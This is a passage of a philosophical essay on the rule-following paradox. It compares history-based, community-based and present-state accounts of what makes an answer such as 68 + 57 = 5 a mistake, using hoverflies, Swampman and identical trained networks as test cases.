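Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, tried to close that gap in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990). She agrees with Kripke that dispositions cannot supply the standard, because people are disposed to get some sums wrong, and even to "correct" right answers into wrong ones. She proposes that a rule sets a standard for someone when following it is that person's *purpose*, since anyone can fall short of a purpose. Some purposes are explicit thoughts, such as the intention to add, but if all of them were, a regress like the one Boghossian found in intentions would follow. Beneath the explicit purposes there must be others that nobody puts into words, even inwardly, and Millikan thinks these are biological.

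Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. He does not steer towards the place where he sees the female. He turns so as to meet her further along her path. Females are all about the same size, so a male first detects one at about 0.7 metres. She flies at about 8 metres per second, and he accelerates at about 30 to 35 metres per second squared. Given these constants, two facts about her image on his retina determine the turn he must make, namely its angle from the centre and how fast it is moving:

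turn = angle of image − (1/10 × angular velocity of image) ± 180°

If the image is at 60° and moves at 100° per second, the result is 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so the male should turn 130° to the other side. According to the biologists Collett and Land, whose study Millikan uses, males conform to this formula whether the object is a female, another male, a dried pea or a flying block of wood.

The fly probably doesn't calculate anything. Millikan argues that the formula is still a rule for the fly, and not just a description of it, because of how the fly came to have its turning mechanism. Today's males inherited the mechanism because it made their ancestors turn in ways that matched the formula, and males that did so caught females and left offspring. Conforming to the formula is therefore the mechanism's *selected function*, the effect for which evolution, learning or training kept it. The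 mechanism had other effects too, such as making males conspicuous to predators, but these don't help explain why it is still around, so they are not what it is for.

An animal can have a biological purpose without the disposition to fulfil it, and it can have dispositions that serve no purpose. A blind male hoverfly has no disposition to make the right turn, but making it is still one of his biological purposes, so he fails to fulfil that purpose. A healthy male is disposed to squash when someone steps on him, but squashing is not one of his purposes. A male can also make the right turn by luck, if the wind blows him to the correct angle. He shows competence only when his turn comes about as his ancestors' successful turns did, through working eyes, nerves and muscles.

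Millikan then constructs a rule for flies that is analogous to quus. She supposes that no approaching female's image has ever crossed a male's retina clockwise at between 500° and 510° per second. Under the *quoverfly* rule, a male follows the formula except in that range, where he stays put. This rule fits every successful chase so far. Millikan denies that it is the fly's rule, because the exception plays no part in explaining how the fly's ancestors caught females. Similarly, a red, fur-lined coat keeps someone warm because it is fur-lined, and adding "and red" does not improve the explanation.

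Millikan then supposes that every normal male has a blind spot for images in that band and does not react to them. The quoverfly rule now fits the dispositions of normal males exactly, and the original formula does not. She still concludes that a male that sits still while such an image goes past has failed to conform to his rule, rather than followed a more complicated one, because sitting still in the band never helped an ancestor to mate. The history view therefore conflicts with any theory that determines a system's rule solely from what the system would do.

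A history of selection can also set more than one standard for a single act, so that the act is right by one and wrong by another. The male conforms to the formula as a means of conforming to another rule, "if you see a female, catch it". When he darts after a distant bird, he conforms to the formula but not to the other rule.

Child would not count the hoverfly as following a rule, because it does not treat one turn as right and another as wrong. He would exclude the parrot that continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 for the same reason, even if a trainer had taught it by giving it a nut for every correct number. On Millikan's account, saying 1004 after 1000 would be an error for the trained parrot but not for an untrained one. The history view is more convincing as an account of where the standard comes from than as a full account of rule-following. Someone who thinks a follower must also be aware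 of the standard can add that condition.

### Rules that animals and people learn

Evolution did not prepare anyone for 68 + 57 in particular, so the view needs an account of learned rules. Millikan takes hers from experiments on rats. A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something will later refuse anything that tastes the same, but not foods that only look the same or appear in the same place. She infers that rats inherit a mechanism whose function is to make them conform to the general rule "if illness follows eating a substance, do not eat anything with that taste again". Suppose a rat eats soap and falls ill. The general rule and the illness together entail the particular rule "do not eat what tastes like soap", and conforming to this rule becomes one of the rat's purposes, even if no rat had ever fallen ill after eating soap before.

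In this way, selection among earlier animals can set a standard for a situation that none of them faced. Millikan makes the same point about a circus poodle riding a bicycle. None of its ancestors rode one, but it learned to ride using abilities that dogs inherited because those abilities helped earlier dogs get food.

An animal may learn something that doesn't help it. If a rat gets sick from an infection after eating harmless soap, it still acquires the purpose of avoiding soap, though doing so doesn't serve the more general purpose of avoiding poison. It might even learn to refuse corn when corn is the only food within reach.

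Millikan thinks that people inherit very general ways of forming concepts, and that applying these to ordinary arithmetic lessons gives them the purpose of adding when they meet "plus". The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) sum up her reply to the sceptic: our predecessors did not survive by following the quus rule. This seems right, but few of them survived by following the plus rule either, so her reply depends mostly on the inherited ways of forming concepts. She only sketches these and leaves the details to psychologists.

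Fred Dretske's 1988 theory gives the individual's own learning a larger role and does not require ancestors. Suppose a rat is in a box with a light and a bar, and pressing the bar brings food only while the light is on. A state of the rat's brain, C, occurs when the light is on. Before training, C indicates the light much as smoke indicates fire, but it has no connection with pressing. During training, only presses that accompany C bring food, and C comes to cause pressing. This connection forms *because* C indicates the light, so Dretske argues that indicating the light becomes C's function. If a reflection triggers C a month later and the rat presses the bar while the light is off, C has misrepresented the light.

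Dretske distinguishes the trigger of a particular press from the reason C leads to pressing. A snapshot of the rat's brain would include the connection between C and pressing, which a neuroscientist could use to predict what the rat will do, but not the reason the connection formed. On Dretske's account, that reason makes the press in the dark an error.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why theorists of the mind turned to functions. Suppose a brain state represents whatever causes it. If a horse in poor light causes the same state as a dog does, the state would seem to represent "dog, or horse in poor light", and someone who takes the horse for a dog has made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. Smith's sums raise the same problem. Functions help because a mechanism can have a function it fails to perform.

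### Shea's task functions

Nicholas Shea, a philosopher of cognitive science, widened the range of histories that count. In his theory of 2018, producing an outcome is a *task function* of a system if two conditions hold. The system must produce the outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and across a range of relevant circumstances. And either someone designed the system to produce it, or the system's past has stabilised it in one of three ways:

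- Producing the outcome contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems of that kind.
- Producing it led the system, through learning from feedback, to go on producing it.
- Producing it helped an individual organism to stay alive.

Shea (2024) roughly defines a stabilised outcome as one "produced now because it was produced in the past". He was responding to Christie, Brusse and colleagues, who had criticised accounts of function that rest on natural selection. Shea acknowledges that their criticism bears on the evolutionary case in his list. Learning is a separate source of functions. If a child learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile, the clapping acquires the function of making the parent smile, whether or not clapping helped early humans.

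Shea developed this theory to explain what a system's inner states represent. He deliberately left aside consciousness and giving reasons, so using it as a theory of rules takes it further than he did. Still, it is the version of the history view that extends most easily to machines, because it doesn't require a system to be alive or have ancestors, as long as feedback has shaped what the system does or someone designed it to do that.

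### Two networks with the same weights

An invented case shows what the history view implies for a trained machine. Arithmetic *modulo 113* works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. To add two of these numbers, we add them as usual and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 68 + 57 is 125, and subtracting 113 gives 12. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of these numbers, so a network that accepts only these pairs has 12,769 possible inputs.

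Two laboratories each train a small network on such sums, one using correct addition and the other using a table that differs from addition only in giving 5 for 68 + 57. We can suppose that the 5 was planted to expose people who copy the table, as compilers of reference works have sometimes done with false entries. By an extraordinary coincidence, the two networks end up with exactly the same weights. Both answer all 12,769 sums and give 5 for 68 + 57. The network trained on addition stopped training before it got that sum right, while the network trained on the table learned every entry correctly.

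Unlike a person, these networks have no sums that are too large for them, so an inspector could run every pair and learn every answer either network would ever give. The list of answers would not show whether the 5 was a slip, and neither would the weights or the code, since they are the same in both networks.

On the history view, only the addition network has made an error. It has its weights because training pushed them towards giving sums, and with these weights it nearly always does. Its answer of 5 contributed nothing to this, just as sitting still contributed nothing to the success of hoverflies. So its function is to add, and 5 is a mistake. Training pushed the table network towards 5 in that cell and away from every other answer, so an explanation of its weights that left out the cell would be incomplete. Its function is to reproduce the table, and 12 would have been a mistake. This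 all assumes that adjusting weights counts as selection or learning in the relevant sense.

Suppose an engineer now changes both networks in the same way, so that each answers 12 to 68 + 57. If the history view is right, she has repaired one and damaged the other. This isn't absurd, since correcting a misprint in a published table improves it, but "correcting" an error planted to catch copiers defeats the error's purpose.

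The case gets harder if the 5 was a typing error and the second laboratory wanted its network to add. The training still shaped the network to answer 5, so 5 is correct by the standard the feedback set but wrong by the standard the designers intended. The rat with the infection is in the same position, because it conforms to the rule it learned even though that rule fails to serve its purpose. Shea accepts that different sources of function can conflict within one system. Deciding which rule the network *really* follows then requires a reason to prefer one part of its history to another.

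Computer files raise a problem that hoverflies do not, because some storage systems detect identical files and keep only one copy. If both laboratories used such a system, a single stored set of weights would have both histories, and its answer of 5 would be a mistake according to one history and correct according to the other. A defender of the history view could reply that each run should be judged by the history of the network the user meant to use. That seems sensible, but the standard then depends on present use as well as on the past.

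### Whether the past fits too many rules

A sceptic will object that a system's past is as finite as its behaviour. Suppose the addition network was trained on only 4,000 of the 12,769 pairs, and 68 + 57 was not among them. Every training example fits both addition and the table that gives 5 for 68 + 57. The sceptic can then ask why we should say that training selected the network for adding rather than for matching the table.

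Millikan gives the same answer here as she did about the quoverfly. The rule must *explain* how the system came to be as it is, not just fit its past, and an exception for a pair that never came up does not help explain that. But this answer assumes that the quoverfly rule is the hoverfly rule with something added. Someone could instead take the quoverfly rule as basic and describe the ordinary rule as the more complicated one. To exclude this, Millikan assumes an objective difference between natural properties and artificially assembled ones. She admits the assumption and says that her project is to solve Kripke's paradox, not to defend common-sense ontology.

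The metaphysician David Lewis had proposed a related remedy in 1983. He held that quadding is less natural than adding because it is "worse by a disjunction", and is therefore less eligible to be what anyone means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Boghossian doubts any notion of naturalness could cover both the properties that figure in laws of nature and mathematical functions such as addition. If Boghossian is right, Millikan's assumption may work for flies, whose formula follows from the geometry of moving bodies, but fail for addition.

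The objection also has a more awkward form. Neither 5 nor 125 played any part in the training as an answer to 68 + 57. We can explain the training's effect on the weights by mentioning only the 4,000 pairs it used, so it is unclear why we should credit the network with a rule that extends to any other pair.

A defender of the history view has a good reply about the hoverfly. Its ancestors' turns succeeded because of a general fact about intercepting moving objects, which holds at 505° per second as well as at 400°. Something similar can be true of a network if its training answers came from a general source. If a program generated the correct answers by adding, it would have supplied 12 if 68 + 57 had come up. But if the answers came from a fixed list of 4,000 entries that no general process produced, there would be no fact about what the list would have contained for another pair, and the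 defender should probably concede that training established no standard for that pair. So the relevant history includes the process that produced the examples, which a complete record of the examples could leave out.

The sceptic can then ask whether the program adds or quadds, since it too has run only a finite number of times. The defender eventually has to end this regress by appealing either to a general fact about the world, such as how two heaps of stones combine into one, or to people who already mean addition by "+". The first option relies on something like Millikan's natural properties. The second is a respectable position, but it makes the network's rule depend on people's rules and leaves Kripke's original puzzle about people unsolved.

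Appealing to natural properties also doesn't help when several of them fit the past equally well. Dretske's rat received food for pressing when the light was on, which was also when current was flowing through the bulb and food was available. None of these conditions is artificial in the way quus is. Millikan can treat some of them as means and others as ends, as she does with the hoverfly's formula and catching females. The rules then no longer compete, but she has to accept that one history fixes several of them.

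### Swampman

The best-known objection to the history view starts from a story that Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of language, told in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996) opens with this passage, in which Davidson denies that the replica thinks or means anything. He argues that it cannot recognise his friends because it never knew them.

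Many philosophers draw the opposite conclusion. If we ask Swampman for 68 + 57, he answers 125, and he can explain how he carried. The history view implies that he has not added correctly, and that he would not have made a mistake if he had said 5. *What Really Lives in the Swamp* gives the strongest form of the objection. Swampman answers questions thoughtfully, so he is as clear an example as any of a creature that represents things, yet he has no history of selection. Representing things therefore does not require such a history.

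Millikan accepts that Swampman has no thoughts, and defends this with a claim about kinds. What we learn from some human beings holds for others because they share ancestors and a history of selection. This makes human beings a *historical kind*, and Swampman does not belong to it, however closely he resembles its members. Shea finds this defense insufficient. Predictions about Swampman would succeed as often as predictions about Davidson did, which suggests that the two share some present property that explains the success. Millikan's claim gives no reason to think that thought depends on belonging to the historical kind rather than on that shared property.

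Other defenders question the intuition itself. Dretske imagined a whirlwind assembling a molecule-for-molecule copy of his Toyota Tercel. Suppose that the original's fuel gauge is stuck. The copy's pointer doesn't move either, but it's hard to say what makes the copy's gauge *broken*, since nobody made it to measure fuel and it has never measured any. The example shows that a physical copy doesn't always inherit the standard by which we judge the original. The two sides disagree about whether this is also true of people. One difference is that Swampman would object if someone told him that he had added wrongly, and the car would not.

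Shea concedes more to the critics. He agrees that Swampman's states represent nothing at the moment of his creation, because there is nothing yet for representation to explain. Correct representation explains a creature's successes and misrepresentation explains its failures, but at first nothing settles which of Swampman's acts are successes. Shea imagines two macaques created by chance, one that reaches for any grape it sees and another that reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. In their first instant, neither is getting anything right or wrong. After a while, the first macaque has learned from getting grapes and has stayed alive partly by eating them, so reaching for grapes has become one of its functions. The other macaque's way of reaching has brought it nothing.

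On this version, Swampman could soon have a standard for his sums, once he had paid some bills and found out where he went wrong. So could the people of the two-minute England, if their country lasted. But this answer weakens the history view, because if a few weeks of feedback are enough, evolution and a long education are no longer necessary, and its defenders and critics disagree only about a short period at the start of Swampman's life.

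Suppose a disk failure scrambles a file and by chance produces a third network with exactly the same weights as the two from the laboratories. Given 68 + 57, it answers 5. On the history view, this answer is neither correct nor a mistake, so three identical snapshots receive three different verdicts. Unlike Swampman, this network may never acquire a function of its own, because it learns nothing from feedback if nobody retrains it, and Shea's provision for staying alive applies only to organisms. The farmer's accidental calculator poses the same difficulty, since it never learned and nobody designed it. A defender of the history view could say that the farmer gave it a function by choosing it and keeping it because its answers were right. The history that matters would then be largely a history of what she did with it.

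Some philosophers define functions without appealing to the past. Cao's *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?* describes a proposal on which a trait's function is whatever it is currently under selection pressure to do. The environment determines this pressure at each moment, and Cao compares it to the way engineers define a training problem for a machine by scoring its errors. On this proposal, Swampman could have functions from the start, because selection pressure would already favour some of his actions over others. Shea objects that too many outcomes would be beneficial in some circumstance, and that a future benefit cannot explain why a system behaves as it does.

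Even if the proposal survives these objections, it does not let a snapshot settle which rule the network follows. Suppose our addition network is still in training, and the program that checks its answers would mark 5 as wrong the next time 68 + 57 came up. The pressure towards 125 comes from that program, which is not part of the network.

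## How correction by a community could fix the rule

A program that marks 5 as wrong does on a small scale what teachers and customers do when they correct a sum. On the *practice view*, people fix the rule for addition by using "+" together, noticing when someone's answer differs, and correcting it. Someone follows the rule by being part of that practice.

Two calculators illustrate how this differs from the history view. They come from the same factory and have identical chips with the same flaw, so each shows 135 for 68 + 57. One is used in a shop. The other washes up on an uninhabited island, where sunlight powers it and a crab occasionally walks across its keys. Engineers designed both to add, so on the history view 135 is a mistake in both places. Any difference between the calculators lies in their surroundings.

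### Kripke's sceptical solution

Kripke calls an answer to his puzzle *straight* if it finds the fact that the sceptic says is missing. The answer he gives on Wittgenstein's behalf is a *sceptical* solution, which grants that there is no such fact and denies that we need one. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he asks when people are justified in saying "Jones means addition by '+'" and how saying such things is useful to them, instead of asking what would make the sentence true.

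According to Kripke, others may say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and his wrong answers are not often bizarre. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 is bizarre, but making a slip in the usual procedure is not. Smith, who answered 28, agrees with everyone else on every sum without a carry, and anyone watching can see where he dropped the 1. By this standard, we say that Smith means addition but does it badly.

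Kripke uses the example of a grocer to show why it is useful to talk about what people mean. The grocer receives a slip marked "five red apples" and counts aloud to five, handing over an apple at each number. A customer who can say that the grocer means five by "five" knows what to expect next time. Kripke treats this agreement between people as a brute fact. Jones needs other people around him now as well as in the past, because they compare his answers with what they are inclined to say.

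As it stands, though, this differs from the practice view, which is about what makes it true that someone follows a rule. Kripke holds that nothing makes it true. In *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, Verheggen (2020) corrects her earlier wording on this point. She had written that the community's meanings determine the speaker's, but now says only that people base their *ascriptions* of meaning on agreement. She also accepts that facts about a community would be as open to the sceptic's doubts as facts about one person.

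The position may also undermine itself. "Say that Jones means addition only if his answers agree with ours" is itself a rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if there are no facts about complying with rules, there is no fact about whether anyone complies with this one. Wright (1984) doubts that the solution is coherent. Defenders of the practice view therefore have reason to want a practice that creates a standard, not just one that allows people to talk of a standard.

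### Commitments that people hold each other to

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher, tries to provide this in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He starts from the idea that people have to answer for what they say. Suppose the shopkeeper adds up two items at 68 and 57 pence and says "that comes to 125". This commits her, among other things, to giving 75 pence change from two pounds. The customer can ask how she got the figure, and she can show that she is entitled to it by adding the prices on paper. If she can't show this, she has to withdraw it. Each of them keeps track of what the other is committed to and entitled to say, and they may disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Brandom holds that what a speaker means by an utterance consists in what it commits her to and what would entitle her to it. These norms exist because people treat one another as committed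 and entitled.

This account bases norms on people challenging one another, whereas Kripke's relied on agreement. People who always gave matching answers but never held anyone to an answer would have agreement without norms. A commitment can outlast the conversation, so the shopkeeper is still bound by her price when she is alone in the stockroom. But if norms depend on people's attitudes, it is hard to see how they could survive once everyone stopped holding anyone to anything.

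### Pettit's humanoids

In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit (2023) asks how creatures like us, but without the ability to follow rules, might come to follow them. He calls these creatures humanoids and offers their story as a model of what rule-following involves, not as a record of what happened.

At first they are only sensitive to patterns, like a pigeon that has learned to peck at triangular doors. Pettit is willing to say that the pigeon believes a door is triangular, and he would say the same of a simple robot that did the same thing. Neither follows a rule, because neither can attend to triangularity itself and try to judge it correctly.

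To hunt one kind of animal together, the humanoids have to think about the kind as well as the animal in front of them. Pettit draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who reports that children between one and three already pursue joint goals and expect their partners to stay committed. Suppose the humanoids call one kind of animal a "tigroo", and two of them disagree about a shape in the grass. They may give up the hunt. Each judges by how the animal seems to them, and neither has reason yet to suspect their own reaction, so neither can be wrong about tigroos.

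This changes once they teach one another. A master and an apprentice have to assume that they are aiming at the same thing, since otherwise the master would have nothing to pass on. When they disagree about the shape in the grass, they conclude that one of them has made a mistake and look for the cause, such as being too far away to see properly. If none is obvious, they ask the others and go with the majority, because one person is more likely to be colour-blind than the only one who sees colours properly. In time they learn to recognise the causes of error directly and no longer have to rely on the majority. A humanoid at this stage tries to use the word correctly and knows that she may fail, which is what Pettit means by following a rule.

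On this account, the surroundings must provide correction by people who believe they share a target, but that correction may not have to continue. A humanoid who has learned to question her first impressions keeps the habit when she is alone. Pettit even allows, in a footnote, that someone might acquire the habit alone, by noticing that her own responses vary and working out what disturbs them. He thinks this is conceivable but unlikely. Teaching would then explain how creatures like us acquire the ability, but would not be part of the ability itself.

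### Two speakers and a shared world

Davidson made the stronger claim that thought and language require at least two creatures and a world they share. He called this arrangement *triangulation*, after the method of locating an object by taking bearings from two points. James's *Triangulating Triangulation* quotes a passage in which Davidson says that objectivity depends on the "mutual and simultaneous responses" of two or more creatures to common objects and to one another.

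The argument starts from the idea that the causes of people's simplest thoughts partly determine what those thoughts are about. But every thought has many causes. Kirk Ludwig, in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, lists some for a person watching the news: the stimulation of her senses, the light two metres in front of her, the television set, the junction box at the edge of the yard, the events in the Middle East and the Big Bang. Verheggen calls the difficulty of picking one the distance problem. She distinguishes it from the aspect problem, which is close to Kripke's puzzle: any set of causes has endless properties in common. If someone has used the word "table" for ten brown wooden tables, we need to know what determines whether a white plastic one counts as the same kind of thing.

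When two creatures respond to the same table and to each other's responses, their lines of response meet at the table, which solves the distance problem. Verheggen argues that solving the aspect problem takes language, because the speaker must settle for herself which cases are alike, and to do that she needs the idea that she could be wrong. Two speakers can disagree about whether something is a table and resolve it without just taking either one's word for it. Someone who is alone all her life (a *solitaire*) can only disagree with herself, so her own judgment always decides the matter.

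Ludwig objects that a second creature makes no difference, since whatever is ambiguous about one creature's responses is equally ambiguous about two creatures'. Verheggen replies that Ludwig is observing the pair from outside, before deciding whether they think at all, and that the account makes sense only from within, among people who already talk. She may be right about what Davidson intended, but her reply implies that nobody could use a neutral record of two creatures' behaviour to show that they had met the condition.

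Unlike Kripke, Davidson does not require speakers to mean what their neighbours mean by a word. They must have used some of their words with other people, but on Verheggen's reading it is enough that they did so in the past. She adds that a speaker must still be committed to her own way of using a word. A promise to visit a friend when it is sunny binds the person who made it even if she loses interest, but if she no longer cares to use "sunny" as she did, the word stops meaning sunny for her.

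### The shop and the island

The shopkeeper reads 135 off the display, and the customer, who has added the prices in his head, objects. She works out the sum on paper, takes ten pence off the bill and tapes a warning to the calculator. On the island, the crab presses the same keys and the display shows 135 until sunset, but no one treats the figure as wrong.

It doesn't follow that the shop's calculator follows a rule. On Brandom's account, the shopkeeper, not the calculator, made the commitment and had to withdraw it. On Pettit's, the calculator is at best in the pigeon's position, and on Davidson's, it doesn't qualify because it has never talked to anyone. Kripke's conditions are easier to meet, since they require only agreement and intelligible errors, but he meant them for people. The practice makes 135 a mistake by the standard of the calculator's users, much as a stopped clock is wrong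 by the standard of people who want to know the time.

The surroundings can therefore provide a standard for judging what something does, and they can also lead someone to hold herself to a standard. A language model's users might provide a standard for judging it without leading it to hold itself to one.

Suppose the shopkeeper throws her calculator into the sea and it drifts to the same island. If 135 is still a mistake there, past use must be enough for the standard to still apply, and a defender of the practice view who accepts this has moved much closer to the history view. If 135 is no longer a mistake, the standard stopped applying to the calculator even though nothing inside it changed.

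The shopkeeper herself is easier to judge. After she is shipwrecked on the island, she still adds up her stores and crosses out wrong totals, with nobody there to object. Pettit's and Verheggen's accounts both imply that she still follows the rule. Kripke can agree, because he says that when we think of Robinson Crusoe as following rules, we take him into our community and apply our criteria to him. He denies only that Crusoe follows a rule when considered in isolation. A snapshot of the shopkeeper would include her habit of checking totals, but not the people who taught it to her.

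### When everyone is wrong

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections that the British philosopher Simon Blackburn raised to communal accounts in 1984. One is that the complaint about Crusoe also applies to a community. If whatever seems right to Crusoe is right because nobody can correct him, then whatever seems right to everybody is right for the same reason.

Kripke denies that he ever defined the sum of two numbers as the answer most people would give. Pettit has a fuller reply, since he treats the majority's verdict as evidence, and something nobody has noticed may be misleading the majority. He thinks that even a whole generation can be wrong. His example is violet, which began to appear in paintings only in the 1860s, and which earlier people may have been unable to see properly. (New pigments would be a duller explanation.)

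An arithmetical case is more convincing. Suppose every school in a country copies its sums from one misprinted table, and everyone learns that 68 + 57 is 135. They are all wrong, and a child could show it by counting two heaps of pebbles, because counting is also part of their practice. This reply works only if some check would expose the error. If these people also counted the pebbles as 135, and every other test they could devise gave the same result, a defender would have to say that they were following a different rule, which would be reasonable anyway.

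Blackburn's other objection, which is harder to meet, is that a community's answers, dispositions and corrections are all finite, so they too fit a version of quus with a high enough cut-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty for Brandom, because the pattern of noises people permit and forbid can fit more than one meaning, just as the pattern of noises they make can.

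Paul Horwich, who defends a communal version of the dispositional theory, holds that a person means by a word whatever it means in their linguistic community. He derives the "ought" from general principles, such as that one should believe what is true. This gives Smith a standard to fall short of, but it does not rule out that the whole community means quus with an enormous cut-off. John McDowell rejects the demand behind the objection. He thinks the puzzle arises only if understanding a sign always means interpreting it. On his view, people trained in the custom simply *add*, and we shouldn't expect to describe what they do without saying so. This removes the gap between the practice and the rule, but only by including the rule in the description of the practice. Correction by other people can therefore explain how Smith deviates from the community, but not, in terms Kripke's sceptic would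 accept, why the rest of the community counts as following the rule for addition.

### A life without company

The shipwrecked shopkeeper learned to add from other people, so her case doesn't test whether someone who had always been alone could follow rules. Azzouni (2010) observes in *The Rule-Following Paradox and the Impossibility of Private Rule-Following* that philosophers have taken Kripke's puzzle to undercut the idea that a Robinson Crusoe could do mathematics independently of any community.

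Suppose the castaway who tallies days in notches has lived alone on his island since birth, and has found that the highest tides come about every fifteenth notch. One evening the tally leads him to expect the water to reach his shelter, but it stays well down the beach. He remembers cutting several notches on one day during a storm, and smooths out the extra ones. Blackburn would say that he has been interacting with his past self through the signs he left.

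Verheggen argued that a solitaire always has the only say, but here the tide also seems to bear on whether the castaway's tally was right. Verheggen could answer that the tide doesn't settle what the notches were for. The castaway might decide that they never stood for days, so his tally wasn't wrong, and nobody would be there to hold him to his earlier use. That is true, but two people could agree on the same excuse. A companion makes the excuse harder to get away with, whereas Verheggen needs a difference in kind between one person and two. Together with Pettit's footnote, the case suggests that people usually get the ability to follow rules from other people, but don't strictly need them for it.

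### Ginsborg's child

Ginsborg agrees that meaning involves an "ought" but denies that society has to supply it. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011) she describes a child who has learned to count by twos from other people's example, encouragement and correction. The child says 42 after 40, and someone asks whether she should have said 43. She may have no notion of adding two, and may not understand "What is 40 plus 2?", but she can still insist that 42 comes next. Ginsborg calls this *primitive normativity*. The child takes 42 to fit what she has said so far, without first taking it to fit a rule.

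Ginsborg compares the child with a parrot that learns to say "green" when it sees green things. The parrot's training explains why it says "green" and not the German "grün". But the objects in its training may all have been opaque and inedible as well as green, and it will still say "green" of a translucent cup or an apple. The parrot's nature explains this, just as human nature explains why the child goes on to 42. Unlike the parrot, the child has a sense that her answer is the appropriate one. For Ginsborg, people mean addition by "plus" if they are disposed to answer with the sum and to take that answer as appropriate, given how they have used the word before. Other people's corrections help to start the activity, but they don't make 42 right.

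If Ginsborg is right, defenders of the practice view have mistaken a cause of rule-following for its standard. Her account could also explain the agreement that Kripke left as a brute fact, since people who share a nature will tend to go on in the same way. But it faces Pettit's difficulty about the tigroo. A child to whom 43 came naturally would be just as confident, and Smith may feel equally sure about 28. If the correct answers are those a person is disposed to find appropriate, this child has made no mistake. Miller (2019), in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, also argues that Ginsborg doesn't solve the problem of finite dispositions, and that she wrongly denies that people's understanding of a word guides how they use it.

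Ginsborg places most of what matters in the individual, but some of it still lies in the individual's past. The child's answer of 42 is appropriate given the numbers she has already recited. If a duplicate of her came into existence by chance in the pause after 40, it would say 42 with the same assurance, though it would have recited no earlier numbers for 42 to fit.

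## Why the present state of a system might be enough

On the *present-state view*, a system's current make-up and dispositions determine which rule it follows. Its dispositions are what it would do in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. The duplicate child who appears in the pause after 40, for example, will say 42 and then 44, and will object if someone tells her that 43 comes next. We can predict this without knowing that she has no past, and on this view we can also say which rule she follows without knowing that. If this view is right, a snapshot does settle whether a system follows a rule, and it is wrong to treat the usual causes of rule-following as part of what rule-following is, as the history and practice views do.

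### What the past adds to a prediction

The simplest argument for the view is about prediction. Let *b* stand for some behaviour, *s* for the full present state of a system, *e* for its surroundings while it acts, and *h* for the history of both. Then:

P(b | s, e, h) = P(b | s, e)

The left side is the probability of the behaviour given all three, and the right side leaves out the history. The two are equal because the past can affect what a system does now only through the traces it has left, and *s* and *e* already include those traces. Suppose a model's weights, code and settings give the answer 125 a probability of 0.98 and the answer 115 a probability of 0.02. An engineer who knows these probabilities has no reason to change them after learning that the training text contained thousands of correct long sums.

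The argument applies to more than prediction if following a rule is one of the causes of what people do. We say that a shopkeeper asked for £1.25 because she was adding. If her adding is among the present causes of her answer, it must be part of *s* and *e*, and it can't include a past that makes no further difference to the answer. Dretske would reject the premise. On his account of the rat, the past explains why a brain state leads to pressing, which is a different question from why the rat pressed just now.

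The equation also holds only for some descriptions of behaviour. It holds if *b* is "displays 5", but not if *b* is "pays with a genuine banknote". Even if *e* lists every fibre of the note in the shopper's hand, learning where the note came from changes the probability of *b*, because "genuine" refers to the note's past. "Displays 5 by mistake" may also refer to the past. On the history view it does, and on the present-state view it doesn't, so the equation can't be used to choose between them. It gives the two identical networks the same probability of displaying 5, but doesn't show which of them, if either, has gone wrong.

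### Dispositions and Kripke's three problems

The present-state view therefore has to get a standard of correctness from present facts. Dispositions are the obvious candidate, because they cover cases that have never come up. *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo, 2021) explains the appeal of this idea before arguing against it. In its example, people use an invented word, "karatakai", for the colour of a certain fruit when it is perfectly ripe. When they come across a shade they have never seen, their past use doesn't settle whether it is karatakai, but they may already have been disposed to call it that. On the simplest dispositional theory, a person likewise means addition by "+" if she is disposed to answer every question of the form "x + y" with the sum.

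Kripke objects that a person's dispositions cover only finitely many sums. Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, imagines numerals in 10-point type stretching from one end of the Great Wall of China to the other. Nobody is disposed to add numbers that long. A function that agrees with addition for every pair a person could manage in her lifetime, and gives 5 for the rest, therefore fits her dispositions as well as addition does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke thinks we have no idea what she would do with a bigger brain and a longer life, so we can't assume that she would give the sum. She might go insane or start to quadd. We could stipulate that she would carry out her intentions for "+", but that helps only if she intends addition, which the theory was meant to explain.

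Error raises a separate difficulty. If dispositions determine which function Smith means by "+", Smith's answer of 28 to 19 + 19 is correct.

Yamada thinks dispositional theories can allow for more error than this, because the relevant disposition doesn't have to be a disposition to get things right. Suppose someone follows the rule "take a pill every six hours," but her watch runs fast, so she takes one every five. She is disposed to take a pill whenever it *seems* to her that six hours have passed. That disposition could make the six-hour rule the one she is following, even though acting on it leads her to break the rule. Yamada offers this only as a first step. It works well for mistakes about the circumstances, but not for Smith's mistake, because Smith sees both nineteens clearly.

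Kripke's remaining objection is that a disposition concerns what someone *will* say, whereas meaning addition by "+" has consequences for what she *should* say. Many readers took this "should" to be an obligation that binds people whatever they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he meant only a conditional "should". For example, a person should answer 125 to 68 + 57 if she wants to keep using "+" as she has used it.

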